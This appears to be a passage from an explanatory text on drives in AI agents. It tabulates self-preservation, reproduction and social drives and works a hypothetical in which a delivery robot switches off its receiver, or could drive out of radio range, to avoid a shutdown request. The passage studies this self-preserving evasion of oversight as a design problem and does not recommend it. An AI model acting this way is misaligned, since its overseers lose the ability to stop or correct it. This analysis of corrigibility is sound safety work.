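| Self-preservation | No preference for survival, but planning that can make survival useful for other goals | As an end: a preference about the agent's own condition. As a means: an unfinished goal, a long enough horizon, and a model that links damage or shutdown to failure | Leave out the preference, give the agent short tasks, or keep its own shutdown out of its model |
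| Reproduction | Nothing | A preference for making copies, or a process that selects the machines that get copied | Leave out the preference, and keep copying under human control |
| Social drives | Curiosity about people or agents that the model can't yet predict | Preferences for company, approval or other people's welfare | Add, remove or reverse the preferences, or reduce curiosity about people |

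Self-preservation is the hardest of these drives to leave out, because an agent can acquire it from an ordinary task, and telling the agent to accept a shutdown may not be enough. Suppose a delivery robot gives "delivered" a preference of 0.95 and "not delivered" 0.05. Its designers want it to stop on request, so they give "ignored a request to stop" a preference of 0.01 and everything else 0.99. Its operators are about to send a request to stop, but the robot can switch off its receiver first. If we leave out information gain, the robot has the following options.

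| Option | Expected surprise, in nats |
|---|---|
| Receive the request and stop | 3.01 |
| Receive the request and carry on | 4.66 |
| Switch off the receiver first and deliver | 0.06 |

The robot would obey any request it received, so it would look safe in a simple test. With the third option available, it switches off the receiver, because it then has no request to ignore. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) analyzes problems of this kind for agents that maximize utility, and the result carries over because the robot's preferences work the same way. The designers could add a preference of 0.99 for leaving the receiver on, which would raise the surprise of the third option to 4.67 nats and make stopping the best choice. The robot might still avoid the request in another way, such as by driving out of radio range, and the designers would need a preference that covered that too.
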